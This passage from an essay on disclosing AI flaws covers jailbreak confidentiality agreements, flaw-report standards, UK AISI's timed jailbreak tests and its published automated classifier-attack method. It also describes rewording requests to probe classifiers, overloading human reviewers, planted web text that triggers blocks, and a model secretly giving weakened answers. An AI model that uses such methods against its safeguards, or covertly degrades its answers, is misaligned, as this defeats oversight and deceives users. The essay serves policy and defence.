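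Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that a jailbreak should stay confidential at first, but object that the confidentiality agreements have no end date and no clear exception for telling governments or other developers. An ordinary software embargo lasts a few months, and the finder can still warn others who are affected. Barton-Cooper and Gleave conclude that the AI agreements protect companies' reputations more than they protect the public. Katie Moussouris, the vulnerability expert who reviewed Amazon's paper, asked why anyone would sign one "for the privilege" of telling an organisation what is wrong with it.

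The ban on discussing jailbreaks that the company has already fixed is the hardest part to defend. An old jailbreak could help someone find a new one, and the Dropbox engineers did get around OpenAI's filter with close variants of a published attack. That is a reason to withhold the prompt, but not to ban all discussion of the jailbreak. Attackers would learn almost nothing from a statement that somebody found a universal jailbreak in March and that the company took five weeks to block it, and a regulator would want to know.

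The companies themselves also grade the severity of jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that the rubrics are secret and inconsistent, so that one company's top-severity finding "might barely raise an eyebrow" at another. Companies have a motive to grade findings lower because they like to advertise that their models survived outside testing, and in a bounty programme a lower grade can also mean a smaller payment. Some secrecy is probably justified in biology, where a detailed marking scheme might show an attacker what a correct answer looks like. The severity scale that Anthropic drafted after the Fable 5 dispute shows that a company can publish its criteria without revealing such answers, though so far it covers only cyber jailbreaks.

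Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits is another reason companies leave reports unanswered. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that a company's records of its models' risks might help plaintiffs prove negligence, so a company may be safer in court if it never acknowledges a report. This motive is plausible, but there is no evidence that it explains why any particular email went unanswered.

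Google has argued openly against disclosure programmes for jailbreaks. In July 2025 its programme for reporting abuse accepted several kinds of attack on models but excluded jailbreaks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025). Google argues that fixing such problems takes "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", and it relies instead on the reporting buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these buttons. One let them mark an answer as unsafe, but they received no acknowledgement. Another led to a form for reporting unlawful content, with a warning that Google might not act. Neither had a place to describe how the jailbreak worked.

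Google is right that nobody knows how to remove the underlying weakness. But developers can often block a particular technique quickly, as Anthropic did with Amazon's, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Google arguably needs the reports more than most developers, because the two models that did worst in FAR.AI's July tests came from Google and SpaceXAI. Both companies exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes.

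A better argument for limiting access is the work of reading the reports. In October 2026 Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its open-source bounty program because of a flood of AI-generated submissions (Arntz, 2026, *Google pauses open source bug bounty program after rise in AI submissions*). Jailbreak reports could take even more work to check, because someone has to run each one several times and a biologist may have to judge whether the answers are dangerous or only sound dangerous. This workload justifies vetting applicants, but not requiring them to stay silent permanently.

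### Legal protection, a standard report and a place to send it

Creating a jailbreak usually breaks the developer's usage policy, so a researcher who reports one is often admitting to a violation. Terms of service may also prohibit reverse engineering or automatic data collection. In 2025, a group of 34 authors proposed that developers offer a "safe harbor", a promise not to take legal action against good-faith researchers unless there is evidence that they broke the company's published rules for testing. The group also drafted legal language for companies to adopt. Two of its members, Longpre and Appel, summarised the proposal for a wider audience in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*.

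Some companies already make such promises. The Edinburgh researchers found one in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI, but in only 18% of those that didn't. OpenAI extended the protection to research on model problems in a 2024 version of its bounty rules, although it wouldn't accept reports of those problems through the bounty. Anthropic's promise is part of its security bounty, which excludes jailbreaks, so a jailbreaker can't be sure of being covered. Anthropic alone also decides who acted in good faith. Any such promise binds only the company that makes it, so prosecutors can still bring charges.

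Longpre, Appel and their co-authors also designed a standard flaw report. It records which system the researcher tested and when, what went wrong, how to reproduce it and which of the developer's policies it violates. If the flaw is in a model's answers, the researcher should also say how often it appears. Our researcher might report that the jailbreak got a full answer to 43 of 50 harmful questions. A year earlier, *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* had called for this kind of statistical evidence and proposed an independent panel to rule on disputes.

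The completed report would go to a new Disclosure Coordination Center. The center would work out who was affected, which is difficult when hundreds of products may use the same model without advertising it. It would then pass the report to developers, hosting services, app makers and government agencies. For a sensitive flaw, it would also set the publication date and handle requests for more time. The researcher would no longer have to negotiate separately with every company, and no single company could delay publication indefinitely.

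Nobody has built the whole center, but parts of it now exist. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems, whose forms had from 7 to 53 fields. Only three systems allowed anonymous reports. Most did not ask whether the reporter had published the flaw or was about to, which recipients need to know to set priorities.

Their own tool begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the last answer is yes, the tool directs the reporter to the proper authorities and accepts nothing further, because even possessing the evidence may be a crime. Otherwise, the answers determine which questions come next. Only six fields are required, but a reporter can fill in up to 30.

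By default, FLARE-AI stores nothing. The reporter can download the finished report and send it themselves, or choose recipients from a list of dozens of developers, agencies and databases. The report is in a format that other software can read, so when the reporter names a model, the tool can add the relevant companies and coordinators. Our researcher would fill in one form instead of several.

It could also spread the jailbreak too widely. Suppose, for illustration, that each recipient has a 1% chance of leaking it before the developers block it. The chance of a leak is then about 3% if the researcher sends it to three developers, and about 26% with 30 recipients. The prompt itself should go only to those who can block it or need to test it, and a description is enough for everyone else. FLARE-AI leaves that choice to the reporter. Longpre and colleagues also warn that any place that collects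 unfixed flaws becomes a target for attackers, which is one reason not to store the reports.

The form's designers consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and had security researchers try early versions with real flaws they had already found. These sessions improved the form but couldn't show whether it will lead to more reports or quicker repairs, which depends largely on whether developers respond.

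Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a more powerful central body, a clearinghouse that would vet the people who submit jailbreaks, grade the findings against a common rubric, and notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time under a limited embargo. Afterwards, it would help the researcher publish and would pay them a bounty from a fund that developers contribute to. It would also publish how many jailbreaks each model had, how serious they were and how long the fixes took, so buyers could compare companies without seeing the prompts.

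In the meantime, they would narrow the existing agreements to keep only full prompts and harmful answers secret. Researchers could describe their work in general terms after a fix or a deadline, and could tell governments and other affected developers before then. An independent expert would hear appeals against the company's grade. The company could overrule the expert only with its leaders' approval, and published statistics would include these decisions. This seems a good compromise because it keeps the copyable text secret and discourages companies from playing down the findings.

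British officials have been more cautious about how much such programmes can achieve. In September 2025 the NCSC and the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests advanced models, broadly welcomed public programmes for reporting ways around AI safeguards. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* lists their principles. Developers should define the scope clearly enough that participants know what counts as success. Before inviting outsiders, they should review their own safeguards and deal with the weaknesses they find. They should also make reports easy to track and reproduce, for example by giving each a unique ID.

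The two agencies also warned that having a programme doesn't by itself make a model safer, and that sorting reports can be expensive. Rowe writes in *Disclosure advice for AI system developers* that a developer without mature security management might mishandle the reports it receives. The agencies left open the questions our researcher most needs answered: how public the programmes should be, how companies should handle attacks that work on several models, and how to judge severity without knowing where a model will be used.

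### Where Transluce draws the line

Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has written rules for the flaws it discovers itself. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated on 27 August 2026, separates security vulnerabilities from behavioural flaws. To count as a security vulnerability, a flaw must be reproducible and meet three conditions:

- It is clearly defined, and people widely agree that it is undesirable.
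- Malicious actors could get meaningful help from it and cause concrete harm in the near term.
- A specific technical fix exists and is feasible.

Transluce generally tells the developer about these flaws first and publishes within 60 days. It will wait longer only if both sides agree and the developer is making a good-faith effort to fix the problem. It may also warn other developers whose systems could have the same flaw.

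For behavioural flaws, Transluce decides case by case whether to publish and whether to give the developer any notice. It considers whether a fix exists, whether the developer is likely to make it while Transluce delays publication, and whether that delay would help or harm the public.

The policy lists universal jailbreaks as security vulnerabilities, and our researcher's jailbreak easily meets the first two conditions. Whether it meets the third depends on what counts as a fix. A new classifier that blocks the technique is specific and feasible, but the model remains just as likely to answer if someone gets past the classifier. If only complete fixes counted, hardly any jailbreak would qualify, so Transluce must accept partial ones.

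The definition works badly when anyone can download the model. The developer can't add a classifier to copies that other people run, so the jailbreak fails the third condition. Read literally, the definition then treats it as a behavioural flaw, with no presumption that the developer hears first, even though jailbreaks of these models need the most care. Transluce handles this problem with an exception, which lets it withhold information that would foreseeably do more harm than good, especially about open models and other systems that nobody can feasibly patch.

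A model might flatter its users by praising bad business plans and abandoning correct answers when someone objects. Researchers call this sycophancy, and Transluce lists it as a behavioural flaw. People disagree about where encouragement ends and flattery begins, so the first condition is doubtful. The second fails more clearly, because the model harms people who are using it normally, without any attacker. If a recent update caused the flattery, the developer can reverse it, but otherwise fixing it may be an unsolved research problem.

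Publishing immediately looks right in this case. Users who hear about the flattery can discount the model's praise or switch to another product, and a malicious actor gains very little. Sixty days of silence would mainly protect the developer's sales. The case for publishing immediately would hold even if the flattery were doing serious harm, for instance to people in a mental health crisis. Whether to stay silent depends more on who can use the information than on how serious the flaw is.

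The recogniser that misses vehicles in snow is harder to classify. An enemy driver could exploit the weakness, but there may be no specific fix, so Transluce would have to treat it as a behavioural flaw and judge it case by case. The policy lets Transluce give developers and providers more detail than it gives the public. This helps somewhat, but the crews who use the recogniser are not developers or providers.

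Transluce makes two other exceptions to the notice it gives developers. It may withhold some of its attack prompts so that it can check later whether a developer has fixed the broader problem or only blocked the examples it was given. It may also give no advance notice to a company that has no reasonable disclosure policy with a safe harbour, or that has a pattern of retaliating against researchers. The second exception gives companies a reason to adopt the protection that Longpre and Appel want, but if a company refuses, its users bear some of the risk.

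Transluce also makes an exception for contracts. Developers sometimes give evaluators special access in return for a confidentiality agreement, and in those cases Transluce promises only to follow the spirit of its policy as far as the agreement allows. Evaluators with this access can examine a model more closely, but they may be less free than others to publish what they find.

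## UK government tests of model safeguards

Evaluators with special access to a model often learn more about its weaknesses than they can safely publish. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested more than 30 advanced models since November 2023. For two years it shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its first public overview, published in December 2025, included how long its experts took to break some models' safeguards but not the jailbreaks they used.

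### How AISI tests a model

AISI's testers pose as attackers and look for a universal jailbreak. Xander Davies reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that AISI's team has done this with most of the leading developers.

The testers need a set of forbidden requests and a way to mark the answers. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI supplied the requests, which were about malicious hacking. When AISI uses biological questions in its research, it marks each answer against a rubric that checks for specific technical details, because a model can agree to help and still give a useless answer. AISI reports any jailbreak it finds to the developer, which tries to block it, and the testers may then attack the new version.

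AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* uses two standards for a successful jailbreak. In its best-known comparison, a jailbreak had to make the model comply with a high proportion of the requests it had been trained to refuse. AISI cautions that this may not indicate real danger, because the answers could be wrong or too difficult for a novice to use. When it compared different companies and subjects, AISI used a standard closer to what an attacker needs, requiring answers almost as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

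### From ten minutes to seven hours

By December 2025, AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. In the best-known comparison, which used requests about biological misuse, an expert needed 10 minutes to jailbreak one leading model and more than seven hours to jailbreak another released six months later. AISI attributes this kind of progress to better safety training, extra monitoring while the model is in use, and faster work by developers to find and block universal jailbreaks.

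However, the expert broke the first model with a vulnerability that was already public, and had to invent a new jailbreak for the second. The 40-fold difference therefore partly reflects the gap between looking up an attack and devising one, and nobody knows how long the expert would have needed to invent a jailbreak for the first model. Blocking known attacks is still worthwhile, because it stops people who can only copy them.

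The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reported "a roughly 40-fold improvement" between model generations, but said that protection varied between companies. The AI Security Institute (AISI) found that some recent models could be broken with basic, widely available jailbreaks, and that jailbreaks were often much easier to find outside biology. It also found open models especially hard to protect. Buyers can't assume that a more capable model is safer, because differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks in data from a public competition.

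The results from 2026 concern hacking:

| Model | Subject | Time AISI's experts needed | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed | Biological misuse | 10 minutes | December 2025 |
| Unnamed, released six months later | Biological misuse | Over 7 hours | December 2025 |
| GPT-5.5 | Hacking | 6 hours | April 2026 |
| Fable 5 | Hacking | Hours for a single exchange, days for longer tasks | June 2026 |
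| GPT-5.6 | Hacking | Often a matter of hours | July 2026 |

The subject of the tests changed to one that developers had defended less well, so the table does not show that safeguards stopped improving after 2025.

The GPT-5.5 jailbreak got the model to produce forbidden content for every malicious request OpenAI had supplied, including in long, multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the version it gave AISI had a configuration problem, so AISI couldn't check whether the final safeguards worked. The six-hour figure therefore applies to the safeguards as they were before these updates.

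Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 describes breaking the model's cybersecurity safeguards as "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". CNAS, citing the same document, reports that AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days. CNAS doesn't call this jailbreak universal, and Anthropic said when it withdrew Fable 5 that none of its testers had found a universal one. A reader who saw only "hours" could easily assume AISI had broken Fable 5 as thoroughly as it broke GPT-5.5.

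AISI and OpenAI went through several rounds of attacking and repairing GPT-5.6's safeguards. In every round, AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking that appeared to leave the model's abilities intact. OpenAI worked to block each one before launch, but AISI expected further testing to find similar jailbreaks.

### What different readers can learn from "six hours"

AISI and the developers normally disclose that a jailbreak exists, what subject it covers and roughly how much expert time it took. They withhold the prompts, the harmful answers and the details of the most dangerous test questions. AISI also withheld the models' names in its December report. The named results in the table come from the developers' own system cards, so the developers have some control over what buyers find out. For example, Anthropic's card for Fable 5 had a section on AISI's attacks on the model's cyber safeguards,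 but the card for its successor, Fable 5.1, did not.

A bank building a customer assistant on GPT-5.5 can infer from "six hours" that a skilled attacker might use the assistant for hacking. It should therefore limit which of its systems the assistant can reach, and not rely on OpenAI's safeguards alone. The bank still doesn't know whether the final version is any better, or whether a rival's model would be. AISI's December findings would have been most useful to customers using the model whose safeguards were broken in 10 minutes, but they had no way of knowing which model that was.

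A legislator can infer that safeguards delay skilled attackers without stopping them. AISI thinks the delay is valuable because it gives society time to prepare before a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widely available. The legislator also learns that OpenAI released GPT-5.5 before AISI had confirmed the repair, which a law could address by requiring a second test. But a legislator can't tell from the number of hours how many people could do what AISI's experts did, and might wrongly conclude that any criminal could break the model's safeguards in an afternoon.

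An attacker who reads the six-hour figure learns that a universal jailbreak for hacking existed and that a strong team could find one in a day. This is mildly encouraging to the attacker, but AISI had already announced that it could break everything it tested, and the figure doesn't show where to look. Gleave and Barton-Cooper want policymakers, users and the public to know that jailbreaks exist, once that is safe, and publishing the number of hours seems a good way to tell them.

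Naming the models in the December report would have been riskier. If attackers had known which model was broken in 10 minutes through a publicly known vulnerability, they could have tried known jailbreaks on it until one worked. That justifies withholding the name while the model is still vulnerable, but not after the developer has blocked the attack or retired the model. Carlini's team made a similar distinction between OpenAI's retired models and those still in service.

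### Why the hours are hard to compare

The time a jailbreak takes depends on what the testers can see. During the GPT-5.6 tests, AISI could read the safety monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of OpenAI's policy, and could see immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. Real attackers have none of this access. The safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version, withstood FAR.AI's attacks in July. A buyer could reasonably have drawn opposite conclusions from the two results, although FAR.AI may have tested a later version of the safeguards.

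Giving testers inside access makes sense if the aim is to find and fix as many weaknesses as possible, but the hours they take are a poor estimate of how long an outsider would need. OpenAI also used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours of processor time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. After it added further protections, the best attack from that search no longer worked at all. AISI's experts nevertheless found universal jailbreaks in every round of their own tests, so a long search that finds nothing is weak evidence of security if someone else is better at searching.

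The hours also exclude much of the preparation. Experts use techniques they learned from earlier models, and AISI expects a novice would take far longer. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how government testers built a system that turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one. Later jailbreaks may take only hours with such a system, even if it took months to build.

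Even with the same testers, tools and access, a single result is weak evidence. If the testers have the same chance of success in every hour, and they succeed after six hours, the average time for that model could plausibly be anything from about 1.6 to 240 hours. On the same assumption, two equally protected models would produce a gap at least as large as the one in the December report, and in the same direction, only about 2% of the time. Luck alone therefore probably doesn't explain the gap, although AISI chose the pair as an example from a much larger set of tests. The true ratio of the average times could be much smaller or larger than 40.

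The same problem arises when testers fail. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports that a contractor, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours attacking the model's cyber safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. This is some evidence that Fable 5.1 was better protected than GPT-5.5, whose testers succeeded in six hours, but it is not very strong. The two tests produced one success in about 80 hours. If the models were equally hard to break, the chance that the success would come in the six hours on GPT-5.5 is 6 in 80, or 7.5%. The two teams also had different tasks.

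Trajectory Labs reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic judged that all of them relied on requests its policy allows, and four produced a working exploit, but only with help from a weaker model. An outsider who disagreed with Anthropic about what the policy should allow would judge the test differently.

Results also go out of date, becoming too pessimistic as developers block the jailbreaks that testers report and too optimistic as attackers find better methods. For example, people had spent more than 3,700 hours attacking Constitutional Classifiers, the safety system that guards some of Anthropic's models, and only one attack had fully succeeded. AISI then developed an automated attack that also worked.

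Anthropic's severity scale avoids some of these problems by rating jailbreaks on what they unlock and how easily people can obtain and use them. The company's card for Fable 5.1 reports no evidence of a critical jailbreak. Buyers need to know both a jailbreak's severity and the hours it took to find, because the two measure different things. A jailbreak that takes a week to find may be far more dangerous, once somebody has it, than one that takes ten minutes. The hours would be more useful if AISI and developers always published them with the date, the scope of the jailbreak, the testers' access, and whether anyone had tested the repair.

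### Publishing a general attack method

On 17 February 2026 AISI published something potentially much more useful to attackers than a number of hours. It described a general, automated method for developing universal jailbreaks, which had worked against classifiers that protected Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026), the accompanying paper, gives three reasons for publishing:

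- The method exploits basic properties of classifiers, so no developer can remove the weakness with a single patch, and people who use classifiers for other purposes need to know about it too.
- The central idea is natural enough that sophisticated attackers are probably already exploring something similar.
- Defenders need to look for suspicious patterns across many requests, because checking each request separately isn't enough.

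AISI told both companies about the attack at least six weeks before publication. According to AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, both companies reproduced the attack with AISI's help and developed countermeasures, which they were still testing with AISI when it published the paper. The notice was about half the traditional 90 days, but a longer embargo would not have produced a complete fix. AISI withheld the code, all the working attack text and some details of the method.

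One objection to publishing the method is that AISI, a government body charged with protecting the public, gave attackers an idea they might never have had. CNAS wrote in June that the method had "ushered in a new era of easier jailbreak discovery", but its examples, the jailbreaks of GPT-5.5 and Fable 5, can't show that publication helped anyone else. AISI found both jailbreaks itself, and it would have had the method whether or not it published.

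AISI mainly replies that reading the paper isn't enough to carry out the attack. It watched experienced research engineers try to build the method from the public version, and they would have needed substantial further research. A researcher at a leading AI company took several weeks to reproduce it, even with AISI's help. AISI had also used accounts that the companies wouldn't ban, whereas an attacker with an ordinary account would probably be banned after repeated warnings from the classifier.

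This reply is fairly convincing, but it conflicts somewhat with the claim that attackers were probably exploring the idea already. If the method took AISI months to develop and is hard to reproduce, fewer attackers are likely to have had it, so the paper gave them more new information. The two arguments are most compatible if a few very capable groups were close to the method and most others can't use the paper. The main concern is then the attackers in between, in Shevlane and Dafoe's Goldilocks zone, who could do several weeks of difficult engineering once they knew it would work.

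AISI could have published only its advice to monitor patterns across requests. That would have told attackers less, but defenders might not have acted on it, just as software vendors in the 1990s dismissed vague reports of bugs. Publishing the general idea without the details was probably a reasonable compromise, since classifiers protect many systems and AISI could not contact everyone who runs one.

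The choice of whom to notify in advance was the weaker part of the decision. The paper mentions notifying only the companies whose systems AISI had attacked. Other leading developers could have used the same six weeks to prepare, and AISI could have reached many of them through the Frontier Model Forum.

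## Systems that show when they are unsure

In the summer of 2023, a San Francisco campaign group called Safe Street Rebel put traffic cones on the bonnets of driverless taxis. Each taxi then turned on its hazard lights and stayed still until somebody removed the cone. The group wanted to embarrass the taxis' operators, Waymo and Cruise, before California's Public Utilities Commission voted on whether to let them expand. *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis* (Taylor, 2023) described the TikTok video in which the group demonstrated the method. One copy on Twitter had more than three million views within two days, according to SFist (2023).

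Many AI systems reveal weaknesses to anyone watching when they report low confidence, refuse a request, hand over to a person or stop. Anyone on the pavement could see that a cone had stopped a driverless taxi, for example, whereas a tester who finds a weakness can choose whom to tell.

### Stalled taxis and the rules that followed

The taxis treated cones as signs of an emergency, as Mission Local (2023) reported after an evening with the group. Stopping was the cautious choice, because software that can't identify an object on the bonnet may also be missing a person in front of the wheels. A needless stop wastes a few minutes, while driving on could kill somebody. Ziwen Wan, a researcher at the University of California, Irvine, who had studied open-source driving software, gave much the same explanation in KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones*. But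 a stationary car can also do harm. The city's police and fire departments had counted 55 incidents in six months in which driverless cars got in the way of rescue operations.

The cones caused limited disruption. The group stopped about ten taxis on its busiest night that week, when the two companies had roughly 400 on the streets after dark. Company staff could reach a stalled taxi in as little as ten minutes.

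Both companies avoided confirming or denying that a cone could stop their cars. A Waymo spokesperson told Mission Local that the group had misunderstood how the cars work, called the protest vandalism and promised to report any interference to the police. By then the video had spread so widely that the companies could hardly keep the trick secret by staying silent.

In August the commission approved the expansion by three votes to one, but Cruise didn't benefit for long. In October one of its cars dragged an injured pedestrian 20 feet, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) withdrew its permit after claims that Cruise had paused a video of the crash before the dragging began. This alleged concealment from its regulator hurt Cruise far more than the cones did. According to California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations*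 (2026), Cruise never regained its driverless permit, and its owner, General Motors, later stopped funding it.

According to the same paper, the DMV had been learning about stalled taxis only from social media and the news. Under rules adopted in April 2026, companies must report every "vehicle immobilization", in which a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and somebody has to retrieve it or drive it away. The paper gives the cone protests as one example. Each report must include how long the car was stuck, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle or stopped on rail tracks, and whether other cars from the same company stalled at the same time. The cause isn't among the details the paper lists, so the DMV may have to ask whether a software fault or a cone was responsible. Still, the reports show an overseer how often the taxis get stuck and give attackers very little useful information.

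### Confidence scores and handovers

Many systems attach a confidence score, often a number between 0 and 1, to each answer. The operator sets a threshold, and the system hands any case that scores below it to a person. If the vehicle recogniser's threshold is 0.8 and a snowy picture scores 0.55, a crew member looks at the picture. The crew then learns about the snow problem while using the system, even if no tester told them about it. This works only if the score is reliable. A recogniser that misses a truck may give the answer "no vehicle" a score of 0.95, so nobody checks the picture.

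An adversary who can see the scores or the handovers may learn which inputs to avoid, or may deliberately cause handovers to overload the reviewers. The second attack can take few inputs. In a hypothetical example, a system handles 1,000 cases an hour and hands over 2% of them, or 20, to reviewers who can handle 50. If an adversary adds 40 inputs an hour that the system is certain to hand over, the reviewers get 60 cases an hour and fall behind by ten every hour. After three hours, 30 cases are waiting, and a new one has to wait 36 minutes.

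The adversary sent less than 4% of the traffic and never got a wrong answer out of the system. The operator could shorten the queue by lowering the threshold, but then more of the system's mistakes would go unchecked, which would help an adversary who is trying to get something past the system.

An overload like this happened in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, without any adversary. A fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of the city. Waymo's taxis treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote assistant a request to confirm that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the requests came in faster than the assistants could answer them, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Taxis waited at intersections for answers.

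Waymo's taxis stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times. Just over 800 taxis had entered the affected area, and Waymo employed about 70 remote assistants, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Even if all 70 had been on duty, each would have had more than 11 taxis to look after in that area alone. People had to retrieve taxis by hand at least 63 times, and one stalled taxi delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, according to the city's transportation authority, SFCTA (2026). Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving vehicles, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software didn't seem to have failed, and called the incident an "operational management failure".

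The worked example is too optimistic because it treats each case as separate. On the street, stalled taxis blocked other taxis. According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, such jams may be hard to clear if the company handles each car independently.

Waymo explained the cause within three days and updated its fleet with information about power cuts, but it withheld some numbers. In January, Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that Waymo wouldn't say how many taxis had stalled. The company claimed that the number of stoppages was a trade secret, and a judge reprimanded it for refusing to disclose the figure. At a city hearing in March, Waymo also declined to give the ratio of remote operators to taxis.

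The case for withholding the ratio is much stronger than the case for withholding the number of stoppages. The stoppages were over, and residents needed the total to judge how badly the service had failed. But staffing figures could help someone plan an attack. In the worked example, an adversary who knows that reviewers normally get 20 cases and can handle 50 also knows that 31 more will overload them. The regulator and the city's emergency managers need the ratio, and Waymo could give it to them privately. California has also found a way to require enough staff without publishing the ratio. During the blackout, one city employee was on hold for 53 minutes, but since 1 July 2026 companies have had to answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds.

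### What research on abstaining leaves out

Researchers have studied abstaining, in which a model declines to answer, mainly as a protection against attackers. *Playing it Safe* (2019) gives the example of a self-driving car that meets an object it can't identify, which might be an attempt to fool it. The car could avoid the object, come to a controlled stop or prompt a person to take over. A model that never abstains is easy to fool, even if it is often right on ordinary inputs. Abstaining every time would prevent this but make the model useless.

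*Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining* (2021) proved that, in its mathematical model of classification, some trade-off between ordinary performance and resistance to attack remains no matter how designers choose which cases the system treats as doubtful.

Abstaining can still expose some attacks. *Transfer Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models on Coding Tasks* (2023) asked language models to summarise pieces of code in one word and let them decline if they weren't sure. Two of the models, GPT-3.5 and CodeLlama, often declined when the code had been altered to mislead them. The paper describes this as a sign of confusion that might help detect an attack, but leaves open how useful it would be as a defence.

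All this assumes that the attacker wants a wrong answer. The attacks in *Playing it Safe* succeed only if the model gives one, so an abstention counts as a win for the defender. By that measure, people who stopped driverless cars in San Francisco by putting traffic cones on their hoods carried out failed attacks, even though stopping the cars was their aim. A buyer who reads that a model is robust because it abstains should also ask how many abstentions an attacker could cause, and who would deal with them.

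Precise scores help an attacker who wants a wrong answer. Suppose, to simplify, that an attacker is considering 20 small changes to a picture, and that only the right combination will get it past a system that recognises vehicles. If the system reports a precise score and the effects of the changes simply add up, the attacker can try each change alone and keep the ones that lower the score. That takes 21 attempts, including one with the original picture. If the system reports only "vehicle" or "no vehicle", and no single change is enough to alter the answer, the attacker learns nothing from those attempts and has 2^20, or about a million, possible combinations to search. Real attackers usually need a number of attempts somewhere between these two, because they can learn a good deal from yes-or-no answers if they choose their attempts carefully.

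The measured difference can be much smaller. In the layer-copying attack on OpenAI's models, access to the reported probabilities cut the cost only about tenfold.

### Telling users that a classifier blocked them

A chatbot can also hand a request to a weaker model instead of a person. Claude Fable 5 does this when a safety classifier blocks a request, and Anthropic then has to decide what to tell the user.

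When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, users saw a notice if their request involved cybersecurity or biology. If the request involved building advanced AI models, Fable 5 gave a deliberately weakened answer without a notice. Anthropic disclosed this in one paragraph of a 319-page safety document. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported the company's estimate that the weakening would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

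Critics objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access to leading models in this underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage" and thought it strengthened the suspicion that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. The next day Anthropic apologised and promised to show users a notice every time.

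Anthropic had a serious reason for the original policy. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a statement in which the company wrote that "visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust". An attacker who sees every block can keep rewording a request until the notice disappears, and so learn what the classifier blocks. A visible safeguard therefore needs a wider safety margin than a hidden one. Anthropic warned that users might see more false alarms while it refined the classifiers, so making the safeguards visible may well have caused more honest users' requests to be wrongly blocked.

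Users were probably still better off with blocks they could see. If 0.03% of requests had received deliberately poor answers instead, that would be 300 in a million, and the people who sent the other 999,700 couldn't have been sure that theirs were sound. A researcher might have abandoned a good idea because Fable 5 gave bad advice about it. Anthropic would also have found it harder to correct its errors, because users can't report a mistaken block they never see.

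The secrecy might not have stopped determined adversaries either. Anthropic said these safeguards were partly meant to prevent foreign adversaries from using Claude to improve their own AI chips (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*). A state-backed laboratory could have read the safety document, asked another model the same questions and compared the answers.

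Anthropic currently gives users a moderate amount of detail. Its apps show a notice when the model has switched and a label for the model that answered, according to *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. Anthropic tells developers that the API, the interface through which other companies' software uses Claude, also reports which category of classifier blocked a request. Seeing the category "biology" helps a programmer at a hospital understand why an application has stopped working. It gives an attacker less information than a score would, since a score could show whether the last rewording had brought the request closer to getting through.

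Telling users about blocks is especially important in biology, where Anthropic accepted a high number of false alarms when it released Fable 5. On its help page, Anthropic still advises against using Fable models for professional biology research. A scientist who didn't know about the blocks might blame the model or the question.

The page also tells users that editing their earlier message often helps them return to Fable after a switch. The advice is reasonable for a person with one blocked question, but an attacker can follow it thousands of times. Anthropic therefore charges for some blocked requests, even when the user gets no output from Fable, to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. It does this only in biology, frontier AI development and distillation (using a model's answers to train another model), where it says its false-alarm rates are lowest. If each blocked request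 hypothetically cost five cents, a scientist wrongly blocked twice would lose ten cents, while an attacker who needed 100,000 attempts would pay $5,000. The charge is slightly unfair to the scientist, but it lets Anthropic keep the notice while making large-scale probing more expensive.

The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and web pages, so text that the user never typed can trigger a block. An adversary might plant such text on a web page to switch other people's conversations to a weaker model. With a notice, those users would at least know about the switch.

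### Operating limits and crash reports

A system can't hand over a case if it doesn't detect a problem. On 17 November 2026 the California DMV called Waymo's taxis an "imminent hazard" and banned them from the state's freeways (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). The taxis had been driving through construction zones (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). Anyone relying on the cars to stop when unsure would have had no warning in those cases.

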